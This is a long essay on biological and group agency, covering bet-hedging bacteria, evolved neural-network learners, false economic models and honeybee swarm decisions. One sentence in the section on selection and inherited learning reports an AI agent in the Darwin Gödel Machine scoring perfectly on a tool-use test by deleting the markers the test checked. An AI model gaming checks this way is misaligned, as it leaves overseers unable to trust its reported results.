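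In Rivoire and Leibler's limiting case, where only individuals with exactly the right trait survive, a lineage grows fastest by using Bayes' rule to combine what it inherited with the new signal. Under some further assumptions, the formula matches that of the Kalman filter, an algorithm engineers use to guide aircraft. But this match requires all members of the population to have the same trait at any given time. Every individual in this limit carries the whole Bayesian state, whereas in the three-clone population that state consists of the shares of the different clones, which no single plant carries.

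*Optimized Bacteria are Environmental Prediction Engines* reaches a related result for bacteria that inherit epigenetic markers. Their maximum expected growth rate rises in proportion to how much information the markers carry about future environments. In this model too, the information is in the individual cell.

### Bacteria that evolved to hedge

*The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria* (Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which bet-hedging evolved in the laboratory. The researchers grew twelve lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that does not normally switch between visible forms, alternately in still and shaken broth. After each three-day round, they examined the colonies that the bacteria formed on plates, discarded the form that had started the round, and started the next round from a single colony of a new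 form. They meant this to imitate an immune system that recognises and destroys whichever form is common.

After eight rounds, bacteria that switched by themselves between opaque and translucent colonies had appeared in two of the twelve lines. Cells from either kind of colony gave rise to both. In one of these lines, the researchers found nine mutations and showed that the last, in the gene *carB*, was enough to cause switching even in the original ancestor. However, this mutation spread only because earlier mutations had made the switching bacteria's immediate ancestor less fit. *Bistability in a Metabolic Network* traces the switching to a part of the cell's metabolism that has two stable states.

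The experiment shows that bet-hedging can evolve from a population that lacks it, but it is weaker evidence for the theory that lineages match the odds of their environments. The researchers always excluded the form that had started the round, so a lineage gained by producing a new form, whether or not that form was suited to still or shaken broth. Rainey and colleagues believe that selection favoured switching because of these exclusions and the single-colony restarts. They call the evidence for this explanation suggestive but not conclusive, though a later mathematical model supports it.

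*Escherichia coli* produces a stable mixture of cells. In a fast-growing population, about one cell in a million is a persister, which does not grow but can survive antibiotics that kill the others. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* reports that a population grown from a single persister has the same proportion of persisters as any other. Cells therefore inherit the tendency to produce the mixture rather than either form. Rainey and colleagues think there is a strong case that this is an adaptation, because the best rate of switching depends on how often the environment changes.

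In 2011, firm experimental evidence of bet-hedging was described as "remarkably scant". *Information and fitness in two-state systems* has since listed many more examples, including corals and drug-resistant cancer cells. To establish bet-hedging, however, researchers have to show that variation among relatives improves growth over a range of conditions, since chance events inside cells produce variation anyway.

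### Whether producing a mixture is an action

A *Pseudomonas* cell with the *carB* mutation switches because of events in its own metabolism. By the minimal standard, a thing acts if the immediate cause lies inside it, so switching counts as the cell's action. It is less clear what produces the mixture of cell types. An *E. coli* cell divides into two, so it cannot produce one persister and 999,999 ordinary cells in a single division. It has a small chance of producing a persister, and the proportion appears only among many descendants.

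The proportion of persisters in a lineage of *E. coli* is like the proportion of heads in a series of coin tosses. The coin's bias explains why about half the tosses come up heads, and nothing has to adjust later tosses to keep the proportion right. Similarly, the cells need no information about how many persisters already exist. The lineage is a better candidate for agency than the population of pure hawks and pure doves, which had no mechanism for randomizing between the two actions. But in *E. coli* the mechanism is in the individual cell, so if producing persisters at a certain rate is an action or a policy, it belongs to the cell rather than the lineage.

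It is more reasonable to attribute a goal to a clonal lineage than to a population of competing types. Its members all inherit the same tendency, and the lineage either lasts or dies out, so we can say what counts as success for the whole lineage. It also comes closer to unity of purpose, because its members' traits evolved under selection for the growth of the same lineage.

A lineage with a fixed mixture still does nothing to correct a failure. The 0.2 clone keeps making 80 percent B-seeds through a hundred A years. Its A-fraction may reflect conditions its ancestors met, as a fly's readiness to learn does, but nothing that happens to the clone alters it. We can call 0.6 the rational policy because a gambler with the lineage's odds would choose it, but the lineage has had no opportunity to choose anything else.

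### Whether a learning lineage is a better candidate

A lineage that follows Xue and Leibler's rule does change its mixture in response to the environment, because its state reflects past years and determines what it produces next. The shares and the crop in the three-clone population also change after every year. Nakashima and Kobayashi show that in a constant environment, if the lineage adopts its ancestors' average mixture after many generations, the learning rule has the same form as selection among fixed types, so the algebra does not separate the two cases.

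We could tell the three-clone population from the learning lineage by growing a new population from one plant that survived the years A, A and B. If the plant comes from the three-clone population, its descendants will have an A-fraction of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, because 0.60 was only the population's average. If it comes from the learning lineage, its first seeds will have an A-fraction of about 0.54, because the plant carries the effect of all three years. We could also intervene directly. Changing the inherited state of a plant in the learning lineage would change the seeds it makes, but changing the shares of the clones would not change any plant's seeds.

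Learning within a lineage is therefore the better candidate for agency, since it has a state that both tracks the world and guides behaviour. A goal is harder to identify, because the rule would reinforce whatever form the parent took even if that form gave no advantage. An animal that survives eating bad food can avoid it next time, whereas a plant whose form does not suit the weather dies. The lineage improves because only the well-suited plants pass anything on, without any plant correcting its own mistakes.

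It is also doubtful that the whole lineage is the learner. In the plant example, each year's survivors all have the same form, so they all make the same adjustment and the lineage has a single A-fraction. If some mismatched seeds survived, the survivors of one wet year would include both A-plants and B-plants. Starting from 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.1, the A-plants would make seeds with an A-fraction of 0.55 and the B-plants would make seeds with 0.45. Each plant would pass on its own value, so after a few years the lineage would have many values and no way to reconcile them. The learner in that case is a single line of descent from parent to offspring, which resembles one long-lived organism more than a group.

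## Simulated learners whose starting assumptions are set by selection

A plant that follows Xue and Leibler's rule passes on an adjustment that arose during its life, whereas a fly that learns to avoid an odour passes on only the readiness to learn that she hatched with. In a computer simulation, the programmer chooses which kind of inheritance applies. The programmer can also read every inherited setting and knows the exact rule for who reproduces, which makes the effects of selection easier to see than in insects.

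### Two loops

A simulation of this kind usually repeats four steps:

1. The program creates a population of learners, each with its own starting settings.
2. Each learner trains on a task for a fixed period, which counts as its lifetime.
3. The program scores each learner on how well it does after training.
4. The program copies the settings of the high scorers, with small random changes, to make the next generation.

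Training is the inner loop, and the whole cycle is the outer loop. Machine learning researchers use the same terms for meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which an outer process adjusts what a learner starts with so that it will learn new tasks well. *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective* (Frans, 2021) lists things an outer loop can adjust, including a learner's initial parameters, architecture and learning rule.

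If the program copies a parent's settings from after training, offspring inherit what the parent learned, as Lamarck thought animals did. If it copies the settings from before training, learning affects the next generation only by changing the parent's score, but selection can still favour starting points from which learning goes well. This influence of learning on evolution is called the Baldwin effect.

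### In what sense the outer loop learns a prior

The standard Bayesian account of learning to learn involves no selection. Baxter's chapter *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (2020, first published in the 1990s) begins with the point that a learner with no bias cannot generalise from what it has seen. If there is only one task, the best bias is the answer to that task, so learning the bias is the same as learning the task. With many related tasks, the learner can also learn a bias that helps with all of them. For example, a system that ignores small shifts and rotations will be better at recognising every handwritten character.

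Baxter assumes that tasks come from a distribution, which he calls the objective prior because one can draw tasks from it. The learner does not know this distribution, so it starts with a hyperprior over several candidates and updates it by Bayes' rule as it works on tasks. The result, the hyper-posterior, serves as its prior for new tasks.

In a related non-Bayesian model, Baxter shows how much learning many tasks together can reduce the number of examples needed for each. If a learner must find k useful features using a network with W adjustable weights, the number of examples sufficient for each of n tasks grows roughly as k + W/n. With 10 features and 10,000 weights, ignoring constant factors, that is about 10,010 examples for a single task but 20 for each of a thousand tasks.

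The shares of different priors in a simulated population match this hyper-posterior if the program copies each learner in proportion to the probability that its prior assigned to what happened. But most programs score performance, such as how much good food a learner finds, so the prior that leads to the best performance spreads. The outer loop is also limited to the settings the programmer allows. Baxter notes that his Bayesian learner likewise needs someone to supply a "hyper-bias", although this can be much weaker than the bias it learns.

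Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, applies the idea to people. Humans learn from far less data than most machine learning systems, and he suggests thinking of evolution as "pre-training" on a larger data set. He uses the term inductive bias, which covers everything, apart from the data, that influences what a learner concludes. Such a broad term is useful because an inherited starting point can speed up learning without being an expectation about anything.

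### Networks bred to learn quickly

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, ran both loops, but offspring inherited nothing their parents had learned. The learners were small neural networks, made of units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. Each network inherited its weights and then adjusted them by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces error. To produce offspring, the program chose parents from the three best scorers, copied the weights they had before training, and added a little random noise.

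In one task, a network had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Networks trained only by gradient descent and networks that evolved without learning both lasted all 1,000. After 2,000 generations of the combined procedure, the evolved network lasted about 5 steps, no better than an untrained one. But it pushed the cart in the same direction as the successful networks more often than chance, which Midler and Pan Vazquez take as a sign of latent learning.

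The researchers tested the speed of learning on another task, in which a network learns facts about plants and animals. Given "canary" and "can", for instance, it should pick out "grow", "move", "fly" and "sing". A population of 100 networks evolved for 4,000 generations, and each network trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, in its lifetime. The researchers then trained networks from different generations to more than 99 percent accuracy. Networks with no evolutionary history needed 1,597 epochs on average, while those from generation 4,000 needed 148.

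Over the 4,000 generations, the error of the inherited weights stayed level or rose, so the later networks had not inherited the answers. "Prior" is therefore a loose description of what evolved, because a better prior should improve a Bayesian's predictions even before they see any data on a new task. The late-generation networks also did not follow the learning order of ordinary networks, which learn to tell plants from animals before they learn to tell birds from fish.

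It is less clear how much of the tenfold gain came from selection. The weights started between −0.1 and 0.1, and 4,000 rounds of noise alone would have spread each weight by about 0.6 in either direction. Networks with larger starting weights often learn faster and in a less orderly sequence. Midler and Pan Vazquez compared the evolved networks with unevolved ones. A population with the same mutations but randomly chosen parents, like the control lines in the wasp experiment, would be a more informative comparison.

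The gain also required a lot of training. The evolving population trained for 40 million epochs in total, and this saved each later network about 1,450 epochs. Because both loops used the same task, the experiment shows that selection can prepare networks to learn one particular task quickly. It does not test whether selection can find a prior that suits a whole family of tasks, which is the problem Baxter's theory addresses.

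### When a false model of the world wins

Economists have studied how selection acts on people's models of the world. In *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020), each agent inherits a model with some unknown parameters, estimates them by finding the values that best fit the data, and then does what seems best. Models whose holders earn more become more common. A model is evolutionarily stable against a rival if its holders earn at least as much as the rival's whenever the rival is rare enough, and evolutionarily fragile if they earn strictly less. In both cases this has to hold in every equilibrium, meaning every combination of beliefs and actions that fit one another.

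One of their examples is a market with two firms. Suppose that production is free and that the price is 12 minus the total output of both firms, apart from random noise. Firms with the correct model know that each extra unit lowers the price by 1. Firms with a false model are convinced that it lowers the price by only 0.5. Both kinds use price data to estimate what the price would be if nobody produced anything. Firms can tell which kind of rival they are facing. He and Libgober's formulas then give these results:

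| Firm | Rival | Firm's output | Rival's output | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correct | correct, when nearly all firms are | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| false | correct, when nearly all firms are | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| false | false, when nearly all firms are | 4.8 | 4.8 | 11.52 |
| correct | false, when nearly all firms are | 3.2 | 5.6 | 10.24 |

A false firm produces more because it underestimates how much its output lowers the price, and its rival produces less in response. The false firm cannot detect its error from the data. When it makes 6 units and a correct rival makes 3, the average price is 3. The false firm explains this by estimating that the price would be 7.5 with no output, since 7.5 minus half of the total output of 9 is also 3.

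The false model can therefore displace the correct one. Once it has taken over, it is also stable against the correct model, even though every firm then earns less than when all of them were right.

An inherited error can help its holders even more if it leaves them something to learn. In another of He and Libgober's examples, players face one of two situations without knowing which. Players with the correct model succeed at best 30 percent of the time in the first situation and 40 percent in the second. A small group of invaders wrongly believe that the outcome depends only on their own choice, a bias that He and Libgober call an "illusion of control". The invaders still learn from experience which situation they are in, and they succeed 30 percent of the time in the first and 50 percent in the second. Their advantage depends on this inner loop of learning, because if the two situations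 are equally likely, no model with a single fixed belief about the game can displace the correct one in this way.

Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, study errors about the other player instead of the market. They look for pairs of biases in which each player does what seems best given a distorted belief, and neither would gain from a different bias. In many common kinds of game, the surviving biases are forms of wishful thinking, in which players believe that others invest at least as much as they really do. Such errors help only if players are committed to them and others respond to them.

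These conditions limit the result. He and Libgober show that the correct model is never fragile when an agent's payoff does not depend on what others do. A fly choosing between two places to lay her eggs is roughly in this position, so a false prior should not give her an advantage if she makes good use of what she learns. But it need not harm her either. A fly that is 60 percent sure of poison and one that is 95 percent sure may both stay away, and selection does not favour one prior over another when both lead to the same behaviour.

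### Whether a winning prior is a population's belief

If each model's share were the population's confidence in it, the population of firms would become practically certain of a slope half the true one, even though the firms collect price data the whole time. This falls short of List and Pettit's attitude-to-fact standard, because the shares respond to profit, and in this market firms profit from an error.

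People also hold useful false beliefs, so something can be false and still be a belief. Each false firm in the example has a belief in a fairly ordinary sense, since it makes an estimate from data and acts on it. But the example undermines the idea that selection on such beliefs is itself an inquiry into whether they are true.

A defender could say that the population's belief is about which model earns more, not about the market. The belief would then be right, since the false model does earn more than its rival. But a record of which firms did better could hardly be mistaken, and the same is true of the flies' record of past seasons.

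The defender has a more promising case when the make-up of the population affects what its members believe. In an investment game described by He and Libgober, players with a false model overestimate how well joint investment pays, and overestimate it more when they see little investment. With one choice of costs, a rare false player earns 0.5 against a correct player and 2.5 against another false one. A correct player earns 2 and 3 against the same opponents, so the false model seems worse against both. But when nearly everyone holds the false model, false players earn 2.5 against each other and a rare correct player earns only 2. This is because the false players now mostly see high investment, so they overestimate less and stop investing heavily when they meet a correct player who would take advantage of them.

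As with hawks and doves, the population's composition guides behaviour here only through the opponents that players meet. It carries no information about the returns on investment, which are the same in both cases.

### Selection, inherited learning and search

In Midler and Pan Vazquez's program, networks do not pass on what they learn. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares this kind of inheritance with two alternatives. Its lineages face the same problem as the plants that made seeds for wet and dry years, except that each individual takes one of two actions, and each action succeeds in one of two states. Growth regret is the long-run growth a lineage loses when the proportions of its members taking each action do not match the odds of the two states.

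In the main example, the frequency of the first state suddenly rises from 40 to 60 percent of generations. One individual in 10,000 already takes the first action 60 percent of the time, while the rest take it 40 percent of the time.

| Mechanism | How the 40 percent lineage can change | Generations until the population's growth regret falls by 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | not at all, so the rare lineage has to outgrow it | 145 |
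| Lamarckian | it closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, and offspring inherit the change | 22 |
| Agent-directed | before learning, it also tries a variant of itself that closes a random part of the gap, up to half | 6.2 |

Trying ten variants per generation and keeping the best reduces the last figure to 3.9. Darwinian evolution is slow mainly because the better-adapted lineage starts out so rare. Without that lineage, this population would never adapt, because the model has no mutation. With these numbers, inherited learning is faster than selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8 percent of the gap per generation.

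The term "agent-directed" suggests more independence than the agent has in the model. By assumption, every variant moves in the right direction, and an external evaluator picks the best one. The agent decides only how many variants to try. To keep its total use of resources low, it should try more variants when each one requires few resources, when it learns slowly, or when each attempt can achieve a lot.

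The evaluator can also have the wrong target. Suppose it favours variants that take the first action closer to 80 percent of the time, although 60 percent is best. The learners move from 40 percent past 60 and settle near 80, and trying more variants only gets them there sooner. Their scores improve throughout, but they end up losing about 10 percent of their potential growth per generation, compared with 8 percent at the start.

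Lo and Zhao mention a real system with a similar problem, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code. One descendant got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

The learners never correct the error themselves, but selection can still correct the population in the model, because the lineage that stayed at 60 percent keeps growing faster than they do. Starting from one in 10,000, that lineage would need about 90 generations to make up half the population. If the evaluator's target were 65 percent, the learners would be much better adapted, and replacing them would take about 1,700 generations. Small errors therefore slow growth less in each generation but last much longer.

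In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) apply the same framework to a lineage of copies of an AI agent. Each copy either completes a task or follows a rule of conduct that conflicts with it. If the environment rewards the task in 80 percent of generations and good conduct in the rest, the lineage, like the plants, grows fastest when each copy has an 80 percent chance of choosing the task. Such a copy earns a reward only 68 percent of the time, whereas one that always chose the task would earn it 80 percent of the time. The result assumes that all copies face the same reward and that unrewarded ones leave no copies, which may not describe how companies keep and discard models. Brennan and colleagues add that matching the environment's rewards makes an agent well behaved only if the environment rewards good behaviour.

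### Agent, instrument or neither

At the end of each generation, the outer loop in Midler and Pan Vazquez's program uses a single mechanism to compare the scores of all the networks and copy from the top three. Whether a network has offspring therefore depends on how the rest of the population did. The fly populations had no such mechanism. The mechanism is an agent under a definition loose enough to include thermostats, because it has states that track how well the networks perform, a standard for success, and an output that depends on both.

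That agent would be the running program, not the population of networks. If the program stopped, the networks would remain in memory but stop reproducing. The program is also an instrument, because Midler and Pan Vazquez chose the task, the scoring rule, the number of parents and the size of the mutations. Something can be both an agent and an instrument, as a guide dog is. But a guide dog has some goals of its own, whereas the program would breed slow learners if someone reversed the scoring rule.

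Selection can improve a population's capacity to adapt even when the program doesn't score that capacity. Frans simulated genomes that consisted of two numbers. The first was the genome's fitness, and the second controlled how much the first varied among its offspring. The program scored only the first number, but the second also rose steadily over the generations, because genomes with more variable offspring were more likely to have exceptionally fit descendants. The second number showed no clear trend when only the single best genome survived each generation, or when the program ranked all genomes equally. The improvement is still a side effect of the programmer's scoring rule.

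In nature there is no programmer to choose a scoring rule and no scoring step, so the programmer's absence is no reason to think the outer loop has a goal of its own. Lo and Zhao's model contains one process with a scoring step and one without. The evaluator compares variants with a target, which can be the wrong one. Selection between the two lineages involves no such comparison, since each lineage grows at its own rate. Selection can correct the evaluator's mistake because it has no target that could be wrong.

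Success itself, measured in offspring or profit, does not seem to be the target. In the market with two firms, the false model spreads even though it leaves every firm with less profit, just as defection spread among the cooperators, and nothing in the market responds to the fall in profit.

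## Bodies and insect colonies: populations treated as single agents

Unlike the population of firms, some populations respond when things go wrong. A human body is a population of tens of trillions of cells, and if you cut your finger, the cells around the cut multiply until it closes, then stop. A bee colony is a population of insects, yet beekeepers talk about it defending its stores or preparing to leave.

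Levin (2023), in *Darwin's agential materials*, describes the growth of a body as the work of a collective intelligence. The body's cells descend from single-celled organisms that survived on their own, and they have kept many of the same abilities. They also exchange chemical, electrical and mechanical signals. Biologists have the genomes of a frog and an axolotl, a salamander, and only one of the two grows legs as an embryo. Levin says nobody can predict from these genomes whether an embryo made half of frog cells and half of axolotl cells would grow legs. He thinks this is because the answer depends on how the cells make decisions together. The difficulty might also come from the complexity of development, since the weather is complex and hard to predict too.

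A body can act as a single agent only while its cells compete little. Nearly all of them inherit the same genome, and most leave no descendants after the body dies. But in cancer, mutant cells that divide faster than their neighbours increase their share of the tissue, just as odour-learners increase their share of a fly population, and this harms the body.

Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, propose a test of whether something could have goals at all. To pass, it would have to survive and reproduce after being moved to a random place in its normal environment. Most organisms would pass, and so would many insect colonies, as beekeepers show when they move hives. A human gene would fail, because a cell copies it only if it is in the right place in the genome. Most organs would also fail unless a surgeon reconnected them.

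A population of flies passes this test as easily as a beehive does, but a mated female fly would also pass on her own, while a lone worker bee would soon die without founding a colony. The worker is more like an organ in this respect, and if anything here has the goal of surviving and reproducing, it is more plausibly the hive than the worker.

### How a honeybee swarm chooses a nest

In late spring, a crowded honeybee colony divides. The old queen leaves with thousands of workers, which hang in a cluster from a branch while a few hundred scouts look for a new home, such as a hollow tree. The biologists Martin Lindauer and Thomas Seeley worked out most of what happens next:

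1. A scout that finds a cavity inspects it, then flies back and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. The dance shows the direction and distance of the site, and she repeats it more times for a better site.
2. Other scouts follow the dance, inspect the site for themselves, and dance for it too if they find it good.
3. Each scout dances less after each return visit and eventually stops, however good the site is.
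4. Scouts from one site butt the dancers for other sites with their heads and beep at them, which makes them stop sooner.
5. When about 20 or 30 scouts are at one site at the same time, they start returning to the cluster and making a piping sound. The other bees warm up their flight muscles, and the swarm takes off with the scouts guiding it.

Scouts dance less after each visit to a site, and this magnifies small differences between sites. Suppose a scout from a good site makes 90 dance circuits after her first visit, a scout from a mediocre site makes 30, and each makes 15 fewer after every further visit. The first scout makes 315 circuits before she stops and the second makes 45, so a threefold difference becomes sevenfold. The difference grows further as recruits begin to dance.

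A bee swarm's choice of nest site resembles selection among types. The scouts for each site are like members of a type, and the scouts they recruit are like offspring. The best site usually ends up with nearly all the scouts. Most scouts visit only one site, so the swarm can settle in the better of two cavities without any bee having compared them.

The number of scouts at a site directly affects what the whole swarm does, unlike the shares of types in a fly population. Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested this by giving each of four swarms a single good nest box in one trial and five identical boxes close together in another. With five boxes, the scouts spread out, so it took longer for enough of them to gather in any one box. The swarms also took much longer to start piping and take off.

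The count of scouts therefore guides what the group does, as a corporate attitude would, but it can also mislead the group. If scouts find a mediocre cavity early and an excellent one late, the swarm may fly to the mediocre one before news of the better one has spread. We can call this a mistake because the swarm used the count to choose a home, whereas nothing used the shares of odour-learners and colour-learners in this way.

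### Why unity of purpose favours organisms

Okasha argues that we can treat something as an agent only if it has unity of purpose. An organism's traits generally have it because they evolved to serve one overall goal, the organism's fitness. The genes in a body usually reach the next generation by the same route, in eggs or sperm, so a change that helps one get there usually helps the rest. Wilson explains that a similar condition applies in ordinary psychology, where we can explain people's behavior by their beliefs and desires only if their minds are reasonably unified.

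Groups are less likely to meet the condition because their members can often gain at each other's expense. Okasha therefore accepts a group as an agent only if it resembles a superorganism, a colony so integrated that its members are like the cells of a body. His example of a group that may fall short is a colony of *Melipona*, a genus of stingless bees. Far more female larvae develop into queens than the colony can use, and the workers kill most of the surplus. A larva that becomes a queen has some chance of founding her own colony, but her nest loses a worker.

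Honeybees have conflicts too. According to Bourrat and Barron, the workers collectively control the queen, although biologists once thought that workers existed to serve her and raise her young. These conflicts hardly matter when a swarm is choosing a nest, because few workers will ever have offspring of their own and a poor cavity is bad for all of them and for the queen.

*Two kinds of evolutionary individuals* uses a related idea, common interest, to decide what counts as part of an individual. Parts must be linked in fitness to belong to the same evolutionary individual, so a microbe that helps its host's body to function but gains no fitness from doing so does not belong. On this view, bees that helped a colony choose a nest but had no stake in its survival would not be part of the colony either.

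### Fire ants that kill queens

Wilson tests Okasha's condition on the red fire ant, *Solenopsis invicta*. Some workers carry a particular allele, or variant, of the gene *Gp-9* and decapitate queens that lack it. They probably recognise its absence by smell. Biologists call this a green-beard effect, meaning that an allele causes its bearers to treat others according to whether they carry it too. Queens with two copies are not viable, so the surviving queens have one copy.

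The killing could help the allele at the colony's expense. In a simplified case, a queen with one copy mates with a male that lacks the allele. Half of her daughters inherit a copy, so the allele makes up a quarter of the *Gp-9* copies in the young queens. If the workers kill every young queen without it, the allele's share rises to half, but the colony loses half of its young queens.

One interpretation is that the colony lacks unity of purpose and the real agent is the allele, whose goal is to eliminate its rival. Okasha supports this kind of interpretation in similar cases, where genes spread by working against the organisms that carry them. Wilson points out that we can also describe the killing as something the workers do, because it takes a whole ant to smell a queen and decapitate her. He thinks we should treat genes or groups as agents only when we have to, and we don't have to in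 the case of the fire ants.

Wilson also thinks that unity of purpose cannot settle in general what we should treat as the agent, because unity comes in degrees. If a single trait that evolved for some reason other than the organism's overall goal were enough to destroy unity, hardly any organism would have it, since many carry genes that get into more than their fair share of eggs or sperm. If some disunity is acceptable, we can always keep the organism as the agent. For example, some plants cannot make pollen because of genes in their mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. These genes are passed down only through seeds, so they can spread by making the plant put more into seeds and less into pollen. Okasha treats male sterility as a goal of those genes and not of the plant. Wilson replies that we could just as well say that the plant puts up with it.

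Wilson seems right that the condition cannot be used to decide whether a colony is an agent in general, but it may still help with particular behaviours. When a honeybee swarm chooses a cavity, its members' interests are close enough that we can predict the choice well by treating the swarm as one chooser. If we treated a fire ant colony the same way, we might expect it to keep its most fertile queens, and we would often be wrong. The same colony could still act as a single agent when it moves to a new nest.

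### A new individual as a new level in a model

Bodies and colonies arose through what biologists call transitions in individuality, in which things that once reproduced separately come to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. In *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning*, Czégel, Zachar and Szathmáry (2019) extend the match between selection and Bayes' rule to these transitions. They start with populations whose members live in groups, so that selection acts both within and between groups.

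Suppose there are two types of cell, cooperators and cheats, and two kinds of group, generous and mean. Cheats outdo cooperators in both kinds of group, but all cells do better in generous groups. With invented fitnesses, one generation of selection gives these results:

| | Share before | Fitness | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators in generous groups | 0.40 | 3 | 0.48 |
| Cheats in generous groups | 0.10 | 4 | 0.16 |
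| Cooperators in mean groups | 0.10 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Cheats in mean groups | 0.40 | 2 | 0.32 |

The mean fitness is 2.5. The share of cooperators falls from 80 to 75 percent in the more cooperative groups and from 20 to 11 percent in the less cooperative ones. But cooperators rise from 50 to 52 percent of all cells because the more cooperative groups grow much faster.

A Bayesian could get the same numbers from a hierarchical model, which is a model with linked layers of unknowns. Here one layer is the kind of group and the other is the type of cell. Each row of the table would be a joint hypothesis about both, with its fitness as the likelihood.

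The mapping also covers groups whose members can no longer compete. If every cell in a generous group had a fitness of 3.2 and every cell in a mean group had a fitness of 1.8, generous groups would still grow from 50 to 64 percent of the population, but the share of cooperators within them would stay at 80 percent. In the Bayesian version, once we know the kind of group, the type of cell doesn't affect the probability of the evidence. Czégel and colleagues call such cells frozen, because their fitness depends entirely on the group they belong to.

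When a new level of individual appears, the model gains a new layer. Statisticians often choose between model structures by calculating how probable each structure makes the data, averaged over all the settings it allows and weighted by their prior probabilities. This average is called the evidence for the structure, and it is lower for needlessly complicated models because most of their settings fit the data badly. In the mapping, evidence corresponds to mean fitness. If cells average 2 offspring alone and 2.5 in groups, the grouped structure has higher fitness and higher evidence.

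Czégel and colleagues prove that the two sets of equations have the same structure, but they assume that groups with their own identities already exist and don't model how those identities evolve. They also measure how common a kind of group is by counting the individuals in it. By this measure, a beehive that grows from 20,000 to 40,000 bees has done as well as one that splits into two hives of 20,000, although only the second has reproduced.

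A higher average is also not enough to hold a group together, since defection can spread among cooperators. Czégel and colleagues recognise that something has to keep the members' interests aligned, but we can't identify it by comparing averages.

Where the mapping applies, each kind of colony corresponds to a hypothesis, and updating is the change in each kind's share of a larger population. The mapping therefore does not make the colony itself a reasoner. When a swarm compares two hollow trees, it uses a different process, which finishes within a few days and without any bee leaving offspring.

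### Wholes that serve the goals of their parts

Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, starts with the goals of a whole's parts, whatever we take those to be, and asks whether the parts achieve them better when organised than when left to themselves. If they do, the whole is more of an agent than its parts. He uses this test to try to avoid deciding what goal the whole has.

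Watson's simplest illustration is a ball rolling downhill. It may get stuck in a shallow dip because it would have to go uphill for a while to reach a deeper valley nearby. A group can get stuck in the same way when no member can improve its position without making things worse for others. Watson describes simulations of a social network in which self-interested members could change how much attention they paid to each other. After many rounds, the network sometimes passed through states that were worse overall and reached better states than any it had found before. He treats this delayed gratification as a sign of goal-directed behaviour.

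A honeybee swarm does something similar when it hangs from a branch for hours or days, exposed to the weather and using up its food, instead of moving into the first hole a scout finds. A population of cooperators invaded by defectors does the reverse, because each defector makes an immediate gain while lowering the average payoff.

Watson acknowledges that his verdicts depend on which goals we give the parts. If a cell's goal is to survive and multiply, a body serves its cells well, because single cells do not normally form colonies of trillions that live for decades on dry land. But if a cell's goal is to have descendants after the body dies, the body prevents nearly all of its cells from achieving it. Likewise, a colony hinders a worker bee if her goal is to lay eggs, but helps her if her goal is to pass on her genes through her relatives.

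His account also allows more things to count as agents than Okasha's does. In models of ecological communities, selection on individuals within each species can change the relationships between species in a way that resolves more of their conflicts, without any selection between whole communities. An ecosystem could therefore count as more of an agent than its members even if none of its features evolved to serve a common goal. Real ecosystems may not behave like these models.

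### Whether calling an organism an agent explains anything

In *Biological agency*, DiFrisco and Gawne criticise the view that all organisms have a capacity for goal-directed, self-determining activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain. They argue that natural selection produced feedback between many levels of an organism, and that this feedback explains the same facts better. They also object that we usually infer an organism's goal from what it does, so using the goal to explain what it does is circular. They apply the same reasoning to groups. Birds fly differently in a flock than alone, but we can explain this by how each bird responds to its neighbours, without treating the flock as an agent.

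In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Philip Ball argues that the original paper attacks a theory many defenders of agency do not hold. He thinks agency is something for biologists to explain and does not compete with explanations by mechanism or selection. Photosynthesis consists entirely of molecular processes, but nobody thinks this makes the concept useless. Ball adds that natural selection may explain why foxes chase hares, but it does not let us predict whether a particular fox will give up or which way the hare will turn.

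This makes agency a respectable concept but does not show that it is useful. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Okasha says that "agency" often seems to be just another word for the ability to respond differently to different conditions, which biologists have always recognised. The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work DiFrisco and Gawne criticise, says that the agency she describes needs no conscious desire or intention and that researchers can test for it. But the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who thinks all living things can act as causes, agrees that the key question is what the concept adds. He and his colleague Henry Potter say the concept first needs a proper theory.

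Treating a honeybee swarm as a chooser leads us to ask what it is choosing between, how often it picks the best site, and whether it would choose better if it waited longer. These are good questions, and they also apply to ant colonies that choose nests in other ways. But researchers answered them by marking bees, counting dances and moving nest boxes. Anyone who knows every step of the process can predict the choice without describing the swarm as a chooser. This fits the more modest view of Bourrat and Barron, who think talk of goals can be a useful shorthand and a source of hypotheses, as long as it does not replace the details.

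### What a colony has that competitors lack

However the dispute over explanation is settled, a swarm works differently from a population of competitors. Suppose each scout could have offspring only if the swarm moved into the site she had found. A scout from a poor site would gain by dancing as hard as she could and never stopping, like Moen's voters who misreport what they believe. The number of scouts at a site would then depend on how persistent the bees were rather than how good the site was. Real scouts have little to gain from exaggerating because they share the consequences of a bad choice.

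Selection between colonies also gives the number of scouts at a site a role. A swarm that picks a cavity too small to store enough honey may starve in its first winter. Colonies are more likely to survive and produce swarms of their own if their scouts gather at good sites and their workers wait until enough scouts have gathered. The share of odour-learners in the fly experiments had no such role, because nothing favoured whole populations for having the right mixture of types.

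A swarm also corrects some of its failures. If the queen does not keep up when the swarm takes off, the workers turn back and gather around her again. A honeybee swarm choosing a home therefore meets the working definition of an agent, even though no bee knows how the whole decision is going.

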